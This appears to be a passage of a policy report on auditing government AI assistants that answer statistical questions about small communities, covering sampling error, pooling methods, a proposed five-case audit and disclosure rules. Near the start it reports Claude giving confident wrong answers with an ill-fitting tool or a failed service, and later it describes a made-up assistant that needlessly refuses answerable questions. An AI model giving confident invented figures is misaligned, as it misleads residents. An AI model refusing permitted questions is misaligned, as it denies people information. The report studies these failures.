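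The researchers had built tools for only part of USAspending and deliberately asked three questions that those tools did not cover. One was how much the Department of Education had committed in direct payments to individuals in 2020. In some cases, Claude had given no answer without the connection but now used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer. Mendoza and colleagues consider this worse than a refusal, because users may trust a confident wrong answer.

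Something similar may have happened when a tool stopped working. Claude gave only one fully incorrect answer to the 19 questions within the connection's scope, and that was when the service for congressional districts was down. The researchers had a separate category for cases where a model gave no answer, so Claude apparently replied anyway. An agency should therefore test what its assistant does when a database is unavailable, as well as when it returns nothing.

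Mendoza and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including instructions to decline questions outside a tool's scope and software that reports errors or missing data instead of returning an incomplete answer. They say these ideas still need research, and their other results offer no evidence that an instruction alone would be enough.

### Differences by region and language

Models can also perform unevenly on questions about the same kind of subject. The Social Science Research Council's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of how accurately six commercial chatbots answered questions about emerging news. Accuracy differed widely between regions and was much lower when prompts were imperfect. Unlike official statistics, news changes daily, but tests on either subject depend on whether a chatbot can find a reliable source about a place.

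Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported significant gaps between answers to questions in English and in Spanish, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Their study covers 151,872 answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. Spanish speakers are a large group in the United States, so smaller language communities could face larger gaps, but the study does not test this.

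Evaluators can miss such gaps if their questions all come from one kind of user. The research organisation NORC is evaluating how well models understand US federal statistics. Its *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data*, which gives the lessons published so far, recommends balancing questions from casual, intermediate and experienced users, and including some that require more than one dataset. This would make a test more realistic, but the test would also need questions about groups of different sizes to measure how well models handle small populations.

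### Assistants that agencies already use

All of these tests used general-purpose chatbots, the models behind them or, in the General Services Administration's case, a prototype. The results for general-purpose chatbots do not show whether an agency's own assistant would do better or worse. It might do better because it searches only official pages, or worse because it runs on an older, cheaper model.

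Complaints are a poor way to detect a chatbot's wrong answers, especially those given to small communities. Majithia and colleagues warn that the harm from a wrong answer is often invisible, since someone who believes they do not qualify for a benefit has no reason to complain. Suppose a chatbot answers 5% of questions wrongly, and one in 20 of the people affected reports it. A community that asks 400 questions a year would get 20 wrong answers and make one complaint on average, while a city that asks 100,000 would make 250. Even if the error rate were four times as high for the small community, an agency would receive only about four complaints from it a year.

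### Failing to find a figure and failing to notice that none exists

A resident's question about disability could put an assistant in any of three situations. The General Services Administration's pilot tested the first properly and the second briefly.

| Situation | Example | What the assistant should do | What the pilot tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure is in the connected database | Mobility disability in ZIP code 04401 | Give the figure and its interval | The figure, but not the interval |
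| The figure exists, but the connection does not reach it | Education Department payments to individuals in 2020 | Say so and suggest where to look | Three questions |
| Nobody has published the figure | Disability in a tribal community of 400 with no published estimate | Say that no figure exists | Nothing |

A better connection can turn the second situation into the first by adding the missing tool or dataset. It cannot fix the third, and may make a wrong answer more likely by providing a tool that almost fits, such as one that returns the county's rate from PLACES.

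One question in the pilot asked whether the Indian Health Service or the Bureau of Indian Affairs awarded more money to tribal governments in 2021. This question involves small populations, but the amounts ($7.44 billion and $4.61 billion) are public, so it tests retrieval, as the other questions do.

A test that leaves out unanswerable questions can make connecting a chatbot to a database look much safer than it is. Suppose residents of small communities ask 100 questions, 60 about published figures and 40 about figures that do not exist. A chatbot that declines all of them gives no right answers and no wrong ones. Suppose that, after an agency connects it to a database, it declines only 3.4% of each kind of question. Even if all its answers about published figures are correct, it will give about 58 right answers and 39 invented ones. A test containing only the 60 answerable questions would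 show accuracy rising from 0% to 97%.

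## How to audit a model when a group supplies few test cases

An agency that wants to know how its assistant treats a small community has to test it on questions about that community, including some that have no answer. There may be few such questions. For example, a tribal area may have only a few dozen published figures, and its residents may ask the assistant only 50 questions in a year.

### What 50 questions can show

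If an assistant gets 40 of 50 questions right, its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.111, or about 11 percentage points either way

Reducing the margin of error to 3 points takes about 680 questions (0.16 × (1.96 / 0.03)²). If the assistant is really 80% accurate for one group and 70% for another, an auditor with 50 questions on each group has about a one in five chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 290 questions on each group.

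The margin-of-error formula is misleading when a test finds no failures. If an assistant invents no figures in 50 answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, but an assistant that invents figures 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 50 questions (0.94^50). Fifty answers without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at roughly 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence would need about 300 answers without a failure.

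Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual formula for confidence intervals on simulated results. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose midpoint is roughly the accuracy after adding two right answers and two wrong ones. The Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89% for 40 right answers out of 50, and from 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

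All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores on a mathematics test varied with the choice of problems. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. An auditor can allow for this with a formula from survey sampling:

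effective number of questions = n / (1 + (V − 1) × ρ)

Here V is the number of questions from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. For Qiu's templates, ρ was about 0.74. At that correlation, 50 questions about a community that cover only ten facts, each asked in five wordings, are worth about 13 independent questions, and the margin doubles to 22 points. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was only about 0.04, so 50 tasks in groups of five would be worth about 44 independent ones. The auditor has to estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier audit, because a test with very few sources contains little information about how much sources differ.

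When the supply of questions is limited, the auditor can also ask most or all of them, which reduces sampling error. If a community has 60 published figures and the auditor asks about a random 50, the margin of error for accuracy across all 60 is less than 5 points, because only ten remain untested. Asking about all 60 removes the sampling error. This works for published statistics, which the auditor can list, but not for the open-ended questions residents ask about benefits or clinics.

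### Borrowing strength from other groups

When more questions about a group are not available, an auditor can use results from related groups, as small-area estimation does for survey figures.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested their method on a program that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each sample had 5,000 admissions, divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. One sample included 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

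Their method treats each group's result as a sum:

group's result = baseline + effects of race, age and gender + the group's own departure

The model can also include average medical characteristics, such as the number of earlier hospital visits. It chooses the effects that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (estimate − observed result)² / sampling variance + λ × Σ |effect|

The first term keeps the estimates close to the observed results, especially for large groups. The second penalises every effect and sets many to exactly zero. The estimates equal the observed results when λ is zero, and all equal the same average when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by testing how well each value predicted results they had held back.

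Structured regression gave much more accurate estimates than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. Two older, simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate. The main advantages of structured regression over them are that it can use other information about the groups and has established ways to calculate intervals.

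*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sum but assumes that each type of effect follows a bell curve centred on zero. If groups of the same age and sex tend to have similar results, the curve for the remaining differences is narrow, and the method pulls each group's estimate strongly towards what its age and sex predict. It sets the curves' widths using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error without knowing the true values, so an auditor doesn't have to set aside any of the scarce test cases for tuning.

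SureMap can also combine results from several organisations that use the same model. Khodak and colleagues trained an income-prediction model on Californian records and evaluated it in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. Compared with calculating each group's result separately, using results from all 50 places typically halved the error of the estimates for racial, sex and age groups, and it made the estimates more accurate in all but two places. In a speech recognition test, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even data from a single other organisation improved the estimates.

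Counties that buy the same assistant could use this method without exchanging residents' conversations, because it uses only each group's average score and number of cases, plus an estimate of how much individual scores vary. The gains are less certain for groups with fewer than 40 records, because Khodak and colleagues left those groups out when they measured accuracy.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested a version of the Fay–Herriot model by estimating the accuracy of Microsoft's language model Phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers for each. The typical error was 8.2 points when they used each type's answers alone, and pulling the results towards the overall average barely reduced it. It fell to 5.9 points when the Fay–Herriot model also used data on how often earlier language models had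 answered each question correctly and which types of task belonged together.

Pooling needs information that predicts where the assistant will do badly. For questions about communities, that information might be how often a place appears in online text, or whether its figures are only in PDF tables. Nobody has shown that either predicts accuracy well enough to help.

### When pooling hides the failing group

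Pooling assumes that groups resemble one another, but an audit is partly meant to find groups that differ. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. The intervals from the standard pooled model that Yavuz and Kaplan tested were also least reliable for unusual groups.

Structured regression shows how a failure can disappear. With the other effects held fixed, a group's own departure stays at exactly zero until the gap between its observed and predicted results passes a threshold:

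threshold = λ × (variance of one case) / (2 × number of cases)

Suppose λ is set so that the estimate for a group with 500 cases changes only when the group's accuracy differs from the prediction by more than 1 point. For a group with 25 cases, the difference must then exceed 20 points. If the smaller group's accuracy is 18 points below the prediction, its estimate does not change, and if it is 25 points below, the estimate falls by only 5 points.

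Herlihy and colleagues found less shrinkage when they applied the method to five commercial speech recognition systems. The systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women, and pooling pulled the estimates for both groups towards the average.

The remedy is to publish the direct and pooled results side by side, with the number of cases, and to test whether any group departs from its prediction. Suppose an assistant answers 12 of 25 questions about one community correctly, or 48%, while results from similar communities predict 80%. Similar communities typically differ from their predictions by 5 percentage points, a variance of 0.0025. The sampling variance at 80% accuracy is 0.16 / 25, or 0.0064. The community's own result therefore has a weight of 0.0025 / 0.0089, or 28%, and the pooled estimate is 71%, with an interval from about 63% to 79%. Someone who saw only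 the pooled estimate would conclude that the assistant did slightly worse than predicted.

The departure test compares the 32-point gap with the variation expected from both sources:

(0.48 − 0.80) / √(0.0025 + 0.0064) = −3.4

A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so the auditor should report the direct result prominently and collect more cases. An auditor who tests 50 communities needs a stricter cutoff than one who tests a single community, because some of the 50 will look unusual by chance. This result would still meet a cutoff of one in 1,000, which keeps the risk of any false alarm across 50 tests to about 5%.

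If the failure were smaller, with the assistant's true accuracy for the community at 60%, this test would miss it about 42% of the time, even with the ordinary 5% cutoff. In their hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in the share of returning patients the program had missed, but they likewise warn that the samples were too small to conclude that the groups fared equally.

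Someone therefore has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe two rules. An "optimist" assumes that the model is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" assumes that it is not. Suppose the required accuracy is 70% and there are 25 questions about a group. By their formulas, an assistant with 14 right answers passes the optimist's test, but it needs 21 to pass the pessimist's. An assistant with 14 to 20 right answers passes one and fails the other. (The more reliable Wilson interval would raise the pessimist's requirement to 22.)

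The pessimist's rule suits a public agency better because it gives the agency a reason to collect more cases. Under the optimist's rule, an agency can avoid a bad result by testing a group less, although Himmelreich and colleagues found that in practice the optimist's scores tended to rise as they added data. They also reject rules that allow larger failures in smaller groups, since these may leave the smallest groups with no protection. However, if a community has only ten test questions, even a good assistant may be unable to pass the pessimist's rule. The agency should then report that it could not verify the assistant's accuracy for that community, not that the assistant failed.

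Kawano and colleagues' validation score can help an auditor choose between direct and pooled estimates. It repeatedly holds back part of the sample and corrects for the noise in the held-back results. In one sample of users' satisfaction ratings, it ranked seven methods in the same order as their true errors. But that test weighted each group by its share of the traffic. An auditor concerned with small communities should weight every group equally, or the score will favour whichever method works best for the large ones.

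### Unequal scores from an equally good model

Even the best possible predictor will generally have different accuracy for different groups, because some groups contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*). A real gap in accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is worse for one group.

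Suppose a county uses a model to predict which residents will need a nurse's visit. No model could be right more than 95% of the time for people with long medical records, or more than 60% of the time for people with short ones. The county's model reaches both limits. In a large group, 80% of people have long records, so accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. In a small group, only 20% have long records, so accuracy is 67%. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many people in each group have long records.

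Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison, which reweights the wider population's results to match the small group's mix of cases. In the example, the reweighted accuracy is 67%, the same as the small group's, so no gap remains. If the small group's accuracy were 55% instead, 12 points would remain unexplained, and the auditor should look for a fault in the model. Using US census records, Pfohl and colleagues found that people's other characteristics explained more of the racial differences in accuracy for models predicting income than for models predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

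A bad model can also pass a controlled comparison. If the county's model guessed at random for everyone with a short record, it would be equally bad for such people in both groups, and the comparison would again find no gap. The comparison is also unreliable when the test cases are a skewed sample of the population, unless the auditor knows how they were selected. Explaining a gap doesn't remove the harm, either. Residents whose records are short because their clinic closed still get worse predictions, and the county may need to improve the records before it can improve the model.

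For questions about statistics, an auditor can avoid part of this problem by asking the same question about every group. Differences in the answers then can't be due to subject matter, although the figures may still be harder to find for some groups.

### A proposed audit with five kinds of group

The following procedure is a proposal. It asks the same question about five groups that differ in what official sources contain.

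| Case | Who the question is about | A good answer to "What share of adults has a disability?" |
|---|---|---|
| Firm figure | A state with millions of residents | The figure and its year |
| Imprecise figure | A tribal area with 30 survey respondents | The figure, its year and its wide margin of error |
| Suppressed figure | A community whose figure the agency withheld | No figure, and the agency's reason for withholding it |
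| Nothing collected | A community that no survey identifies | No figure, because none seems to exist, and a suggestion of whom to ask |
| Invented group | A plausible community that does not exist | No figure, and a request to check the name |

The most important comparison is between small groups with an imprecise figure and small groups for which nobody has collected data. Earlier experiments omitted this comparison, which shows whether an assistant responds to the missing data or only to a group's size.

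Comparing the invented groups with real ones helps show whether an assistant recognises that it lacks a figure or only that it doesn't know a name. It may decline a question about an invented village because it has never encountered the name, yet give a number for a real village that has no data. The auditor can also write as many unanswerable questions about invented groups as the audit needs. The auditor should check each name with local experts, since a small or unrecognised community may already use it. If the auditor publishes the names, they will appear in later searches, so each new round needs new names.

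A workable audit might have 40 topics, such as disability, household size and internet access, with five new communities for each topic to keep the questions closer to independent. The auditor should choose the real communities at random from a list. Complaints are a poor source of cases. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. The estimates were biased, and larger samples did not remove the bias.

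### Scoring four things separately

One overall score would mix failures that need different remedies, so the auditor should score four parts of each answer separately.

An auditor first checks the value the assistant gives. If a published figure exists, the value should match it for the right place, year and definition. This tests agreement with the published record, which may itself be wrong about an undercounted group.

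The second is the stated uncertainty. An assistant that gives the right figure for a small group earns this point only if it also gives the figure's margin of error. If the assistant gives its own estimate with a range, the auditor should check across many questions how often such ranges contain the published figure.

The third is abstention. In the last three cases, the assistant should not present a number as the group's figure. It can offer the county's rate if it labels it as a substitute, and the auditor should count that as abstaining. An unlabelled substitute counts as an invented figure. In the first two cases, declining counts as a needless refusal.

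The fourth is the reason the assistant gives for not answering. If it calls a suppressed figure "unavailable", it has abstained correctly, but the resident does not learn that the agency may hold a number. If it answers that nobody has surveyed a village that does not exist, it has made up the explanation.

The table shows made-up results for two imaginary assistants, each answering 40 questions per case in the plain wording and without search.

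| Made-up results | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm figure:** right, wrong, declined | 36, 4, 0 | 34, 2, 4 |
| **Imprecise figure:** right, wrong, declined | 24, 14, 2 | 26, 4, 10 |
| Right answers that gave the margin of error | 3 of 24 | 18 of 26 |
| **Suppressed figure:** declined (with the right reason) | 4 (1) | 28 (9) |
| **Nothing collected:** declined (with the right reason) | 4 (1) | 26 (12) |
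| **Invented group:** declined (with the right reason) | 16 (14) | 36 (30) |

Both assistants answer 60 of the 80 answerable questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would rate them equal at 75%. But X gives 114 wrong or invented figures in total (18 on the answerable questions and 96 on the rest), while Y gives 36.

Model X declines to answer for 40% of invented groups, 10% of real groups with no data, and 5% of small groups that do have a figure. It has some ability to notice unfamiliar names but little ability to notice missing figures. Its refusals rise by only 5 points when the figure is missing, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so it may not be able to tell the difference at all. Model Y's refusals rise from 25% to 65% when the figure is missing, a difference of 40 points with a margin of about 20.

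Y needlessly refuses a quarter of the answerable questions about small groups, compared with a tenth of those about large ones. Its answers also rarely mention that an agency has suppressed a figure, which could leave residents unaware that they can ask for it. X's developer should work on abstention, and Y's on finding small groups' figures and the reasons some are missing.

An assistant that refused every question about a small group would do better than Y on all three unanswerable cases, but auditors could identify it by its refusals of questions it could have answered.

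The table groups results by kind of community. Each real community appears in only one or two questions, so the table can't show whether either assistant fails a particular community. To find out, the auditor has to ask more questions about that community and report the direct and pooled results together.

### Repeating the test with search and other wordings

The auditor should run every question with and without the assistant's search tool or database, and record what the tool returned. Suppose search raises Y's correct answers on small groups from 26 to 36 and cuts its needless refusals from ten to two. But for communities with no data, search returns county rates, and Y's correct refusals fall from 26 to 14 while its invented figures rise from 14 to 26. An accuracy test would miss this increase in invented figures.

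The auditor should also word each question in several ways. One version should be plain, as a resident would ask it. Another can mention that the figure may not exist, because the wording of the prompt alone can make a model abstain. A third can use the community's own language or idiom. The auditor should report the result from the plain version as the main result, since few residents will add a warning. Each group should be asked about in a separate conversation, as in coherence checks.

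Asking 200 questions in three wordings, with search on and off, produces 1,200 answers. The auditor cannot treat these as 1,200 independent cases, because they cover only 40 topics. Herlihy and colleagues' speech data similarly contained 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. The effects of race and gender seemed to compound each other when the researchers treated the recordings as independent, but that evidence disappeared when they averaged the results for each speaker.

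Mixed models, a form of regression with separate terms for such sources of variation, can handle this structure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes how these models can estimate each question's difficulty and how much each source contributes to the variation. *DEPART* (2026) uses a similar approach to separate the effects of language, model and benchmark when many language-benchmark combinations have only one trial.

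If the agency adjusts the assistant's instructions after a pilot, it should exclude from the final test any question that shares a community or table with a pilot question. In Qiu's first analysis, pilot and test questions came from different templates, but most of the original problems behind the pilot templates also appeared in the test in other versions. Information could leak in the same way if the pilot asked for a community's disability rate and the test asked for its number of disabled adults.

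Another language model can help score the 1,200 answers, but people need to check its scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from a judge model's raw scores. Suppose the judge marks 70% of the answers correct. People check a random 100 and find that the judge's percentage for those answers is 6 points too high. The corrected figure is 64%, with extra uncertainty because people checked only 100 answers. The random check should include enough answers about small groups to show whether the judge is less accurate on them.

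### Who chooses the groups and checks the answers

The people who choose the groups decide which failures the audit can find. Herlihy and colleagues note that categories such as race are often contested, and that assigning people to them can put members of marginalised groups at risk. Community representatives should therefore help choose the groups, their names and the questions, and should be able to keep a community out of the published results. The agency should fix the list before testing begins, so that nobody can drop a group after seeing its score. The vendor shouldn't choose the groups or score the answers, because it benefits from a good result.

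Statisticians from the agency that publishes the data should confirm which figures exist and which the agency has withheld. It is much harder to establish that nobody has collected a figure, because a tribal health office or local charity may have a count that a search of national databases would miss. For each such case, the auditor should record where they looked and whom they asked, and get confirmation from someone in the community. If a count turns up later, the auditor should reclassify the question and rescore it. Two people should independently score the reasons the assistant gives, since scoring these takes the most judgement.

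Some steps rest on tested methods, while others are new and need a trial.

| Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Intervals for small samples | Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues |
| Allowing for related questions | Qiu's tests on mathematics and programming benchmarks |
| Pooling results across groups | Tests by Herlihy, Khodak, Kawano and their colleagues, none on questions about population statistics |
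| Choosing between direct and pooled results | Kawano and colleagues' test on satisfaction ratings |
| Testing for departures | Standard statistics, with little power in very small groups |
| Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions | Earlier abstention benchmarks, though not with groups of different sizes |
| Asking one question about five kinds of group | Proposal |
| Scoring the reason for a missing figure | Proposal |
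| Having communities choose groups and confirm gaps | Proposal |

A first trial could use statistics from a single agency, whose staff can say exactly which figures they withheld. The trial should measure how often two scorers agree. It should also test whether the ranking of assistants stays the same with a new set of communities, because a change would mean that 40 topics are too few.

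## What a public agency should disclose, and to whom

After an audit, the county health department knows which kinds of communities its assistant invents figures for. The resident who asks about disability in a community of 400 does not know this unless the department tells them. None of the main government rules on AI in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada clearly requires the department to do so.

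### What current rules require

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment, in which it summarises the system's data and assesses whether that data suits the purpose.

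The summary must describe, "when applicable", what the data contains about groups protected by discrimination law. Those groups are broad, so an agency could truthfully write that its data includes American Indian people without mentioning that it includes nobody from a particular tribe. The memorandum also doesn't require the agency to publish the assessment. The public gets a yearly inventory of AI uses and summaries of any waivers.

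A federal system that chose which patients a nurse visits would probably count as high-impact, while a chatbot that only answers questions about statistics probably would not. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to the county.

OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), comes closer. It carries out an executive order against ideological bias in government AI, but under one of its clauses, language models that federal agencies buy "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The lack of a disability figure for a community is plainly such a case. The memorandum contains no test for this, no request for results by group, and no requirement that agencies tell the public when a model fails. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory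 purchasing policy to carry out the memorandum. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The EU's AI Act has the most specific wording on data gaps. In the European Commission's online copy of the amended Act, *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to identify data gaps that prevent them from complying with the Act, and to work out how to address them. Their data must be "sufficiently representative", including, where applicable, of the groups on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the place where it will operate. *Article 13* requires developers to give instructions to the organisations using their systems. These must describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups. A health department could therefore learn that a system is unreliable for a group, but neither article requires the developer to tell the group.

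Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. But an assistant that only answers questions about statistics is unlikely to be high-risk. The main duty for ordinary chatbots, in force since 2 August 2026, is to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system.

The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems that public bodies mostly use. Another law firm, Cooley, gives 2 August 2030 as the date for public authorities in general. But that date appears in a paragraph of the regulation about systems already on the market, so an agency that buys a newly launched system in 2028 should not count on the extra time.

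The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records of the tools government uses. Since 2024, central departments have had to publish a record for each tool that interacts directly with the public, such as a chatbot, or significantly influences decisions. Local councils can use the template voluntarily. The 2025 version has questions about how complete and representative the data is, how the tool performs and what its risks are. A department could answer the question about data by naming the communities missing from it, or by writing that it covers the whole country.

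Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended in June 2025, binds federal institutions that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people. It does not cover chatbots that play no part in such decisions. Institutions must publish an impact assessment and test for unintended bias before launch. For all but the lowest-risk systems, they must also consider how effects differ by gender and other characteristics.

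| Rule | Covers a chatbot that only gives information? | Requires an agency to report ignorance about a named small group? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB, M-25-21 | Only in the yearly inventory, unless high-impact | No, though an impact assessment could mention it |
| OMB, M-26-04 | Yes, if a federal agency bought the model | No, but the model itself must acknowledge uncertainty |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 13 | Usually not | No, but the developer may have to tell the agency |
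| UK recording standard | Yes, in central government | No, though the template has room for it |
| Canada's directive | No | No, though testing may reveal it |

Divided responsibilities may be part of the reason. *When AI Enters Federal Statistics* (2026) notes that the US government's framework for data quality and its framework for trustworthy AI do not refer to each other. A statistician can publish a margin of error and an AI officer can document a model without either checking that the resident sees the margin.

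### Notes that travel with the data

An agency can attach a note to each figure explaining how precise the figure is and what it can be used for. The model then doesn't have to infer that 30 respondents are too few for a comparison.

*AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proposes that US statistical agencies work out together how to supply data to AI models with the context needed to judge its quality. The guidance comes from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group of experts from those agencies, which also encouraged agencies to try the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to databases. The Census Bureau has since published a server that lets outside models query its data through the protocol, though it does not yet cover everything, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI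 access to public data*.

A demonstration in early 2026 suggests that such connections can pass on a figure's uncertainty. Bella Mendoza, who had helped run the federal pilot of connections to official data, asked Claude what share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, slept too little. Claude found no figure without the connection, but with it gave the figure, its confidence interval and the county's population. This is only one answer, and it concerns a county of more than 800,000 people, where intervals are narrow and leaving them out does little harm.

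The most relevant experiment, by Brock Webb (2026) in *Pragmatics*, compared three ways of helping a model with Census data, using 39 questions, about 60% of which were awkward cases. In one condition, the model had only the tools for fetching data. In another, it also received passages that a search program picked from 354 pages of documentation, cut into 311 pieces. In the last, it received notes from a set of 36 that an expert distilled from the same pages. For example, a note might be a warning that a small county's poverty estimate is too imprecise, with a recommendation to use the five-year figure.

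The same model answered 39 questions under three conditions, producing 117 answers. open-census-mcp-server's *CQS Evaluation Pipeline* (2026) describes the scoring. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared the answers in pairs, with the condition behind each answer hidden. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on five qualities, including how well it communicated uncertainty. Each judge scored every pair six times, three times in each order, to cancel any bias toward the answer shown first. With three pairs of answers per question, this produced 2,106 judgements. Webb averaged these for each question before testing for differences.

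The curated notes beat the retrieved passages by 0.92 standard deviations and no guidance by 1.44. The notes helped most with communicating uncertainty. Webb also checked the numerical claims in each answer against the data the model had fetched. With notes, 91.2% of the claims matched the data or were correctly calculated from it, compared with 74.6% with retrieved passages.

Standard deviations can make a modest gain sound large. open-census-mcp-server's *RAG Ablation Findings* (2026) gives the scores themselves from an earlier run with 35 notes:

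| Average score, from 0 to 2 | No guidance | Retrieved passages | Curated notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right data | 1.13 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| Communicating uncertainty | 0.39 | 1.09 | 1.55 |
| Judging whether the data suits the question | 0.54 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| All five qualities | 0.77 | 1.43 | 1.61 |

Overall, the notes were only 0.18 points better than the passages, and they were worse for choosing data. Their advantage was largest on uncertainty, where a small community most needs it. The scores for no guidance are probably too low, because the model apparently had no access to the data in that run either.

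The experiment also used language models as judges, so the scores don't show whether a resident would understand the answers. Webb developed both the notes and the test, and because the scoring rewards expert caution, it favours answers based on the notes. An independent team should repeat the experiment with human readers and questions Webb has not seen. Even so, the result supports providing such notes. Writing the 35 notes took only a few days of expert time, and every assistant that uses the data can then receive them.

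In *FCSM 2026 Talk Notes* (2026), Webb also argues that notes should always accompany the data because a model can't reliably judge when it needs them. The earlier experiments on confidence suggest the same.

Agencies should also publish records for missing figures, since notes attached to published figures do not cover them. Each record should include a code for why the figure is missing: not collected, discontinued, withheld as unreliable or withheld for privacy. A query about disability in the community of 400 would then return "not collected, last checked November 2026" instead of an empty table. Nobody seems to have tested these records with language models, but Webb's design would work for such a test if half of the questions had no answer.

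### How people read stated uncertainty

Whether a warning helps residents depends partly on its wording. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which readers saw facts such as the unemployment rate with or without a statement of uncertainty. Numerical ranges made people see the figures as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in the figures and the source. Vague wording, such as saying that a number could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more.

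These results are reassuring for an agency that fears admitting uncertainty will weaken confidence in official figures. But the ranges in these experiments were mostly narrow and concerned national statistics. The experiments can't rule out that a range of 8% to 39% would lead people to conclude that the survey is worthless.

Readers can also misjudge uncertainty that is described only in words. A resident who reads that a figure is "somewhat uncertain" could imagine a margin of 2 points or 20. Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret the probability terms in reports by the UN's climate panel. People generally took "very likely" to mean a lower chance than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

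Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested chatbot wording in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, where 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often models were right when they read the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. A long, fluent paragraph about disability could therefore cancel out the warning at its end.

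None of these experiments asked members of a small community about their own community. These members may be better than the public at spotting a wrong figure, or more hurt by being told that no figure exists.

### A proposal for disclosure at three levels

Residents, community organisations and government buyers need different information, so the agency should disclose it in three places.

| Place | Main readers | Contents |
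|---|---|---|
| The answer | The resident | The figure and its range, or the reason there is none, and where to ask next |
| The system's public record | Community representatives, journalists and researchers | Data sources, known gaps, audit results by group, and a contact for corrections |
| The procurement file | Buyers, auditors and lawyers | The vendor's test results, the assistant's instructions, secret test questions and contract remedies |

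The arrangement has not been tested as a whole. It uses the rules above where they help, and a county not bound by any of them could adopt it as its own policy.

### In the answer

Suppose a survey reached 30 adults in the resident's tribal area and six reported a disability. The assistant could reply:

> The survey estimate is 20%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, because only about 30 adults answered. The estimate is too rough to tell whether disability is more common here than in the rest of the county. The range does not account for people the survey missed. Your tribal health office may have a more exact count.

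The notice gives the range in its first sentence, so readers still see it if a phone shows only the first line. It also names a use for which the figure is unsuitable, because many people will not know which uses a range of 31 points rules out. The third sentence covers undercounting, which a margin of error does not account for.

For a structural gap, the notice should contain no number that a hurried reader could mistake for the answer:

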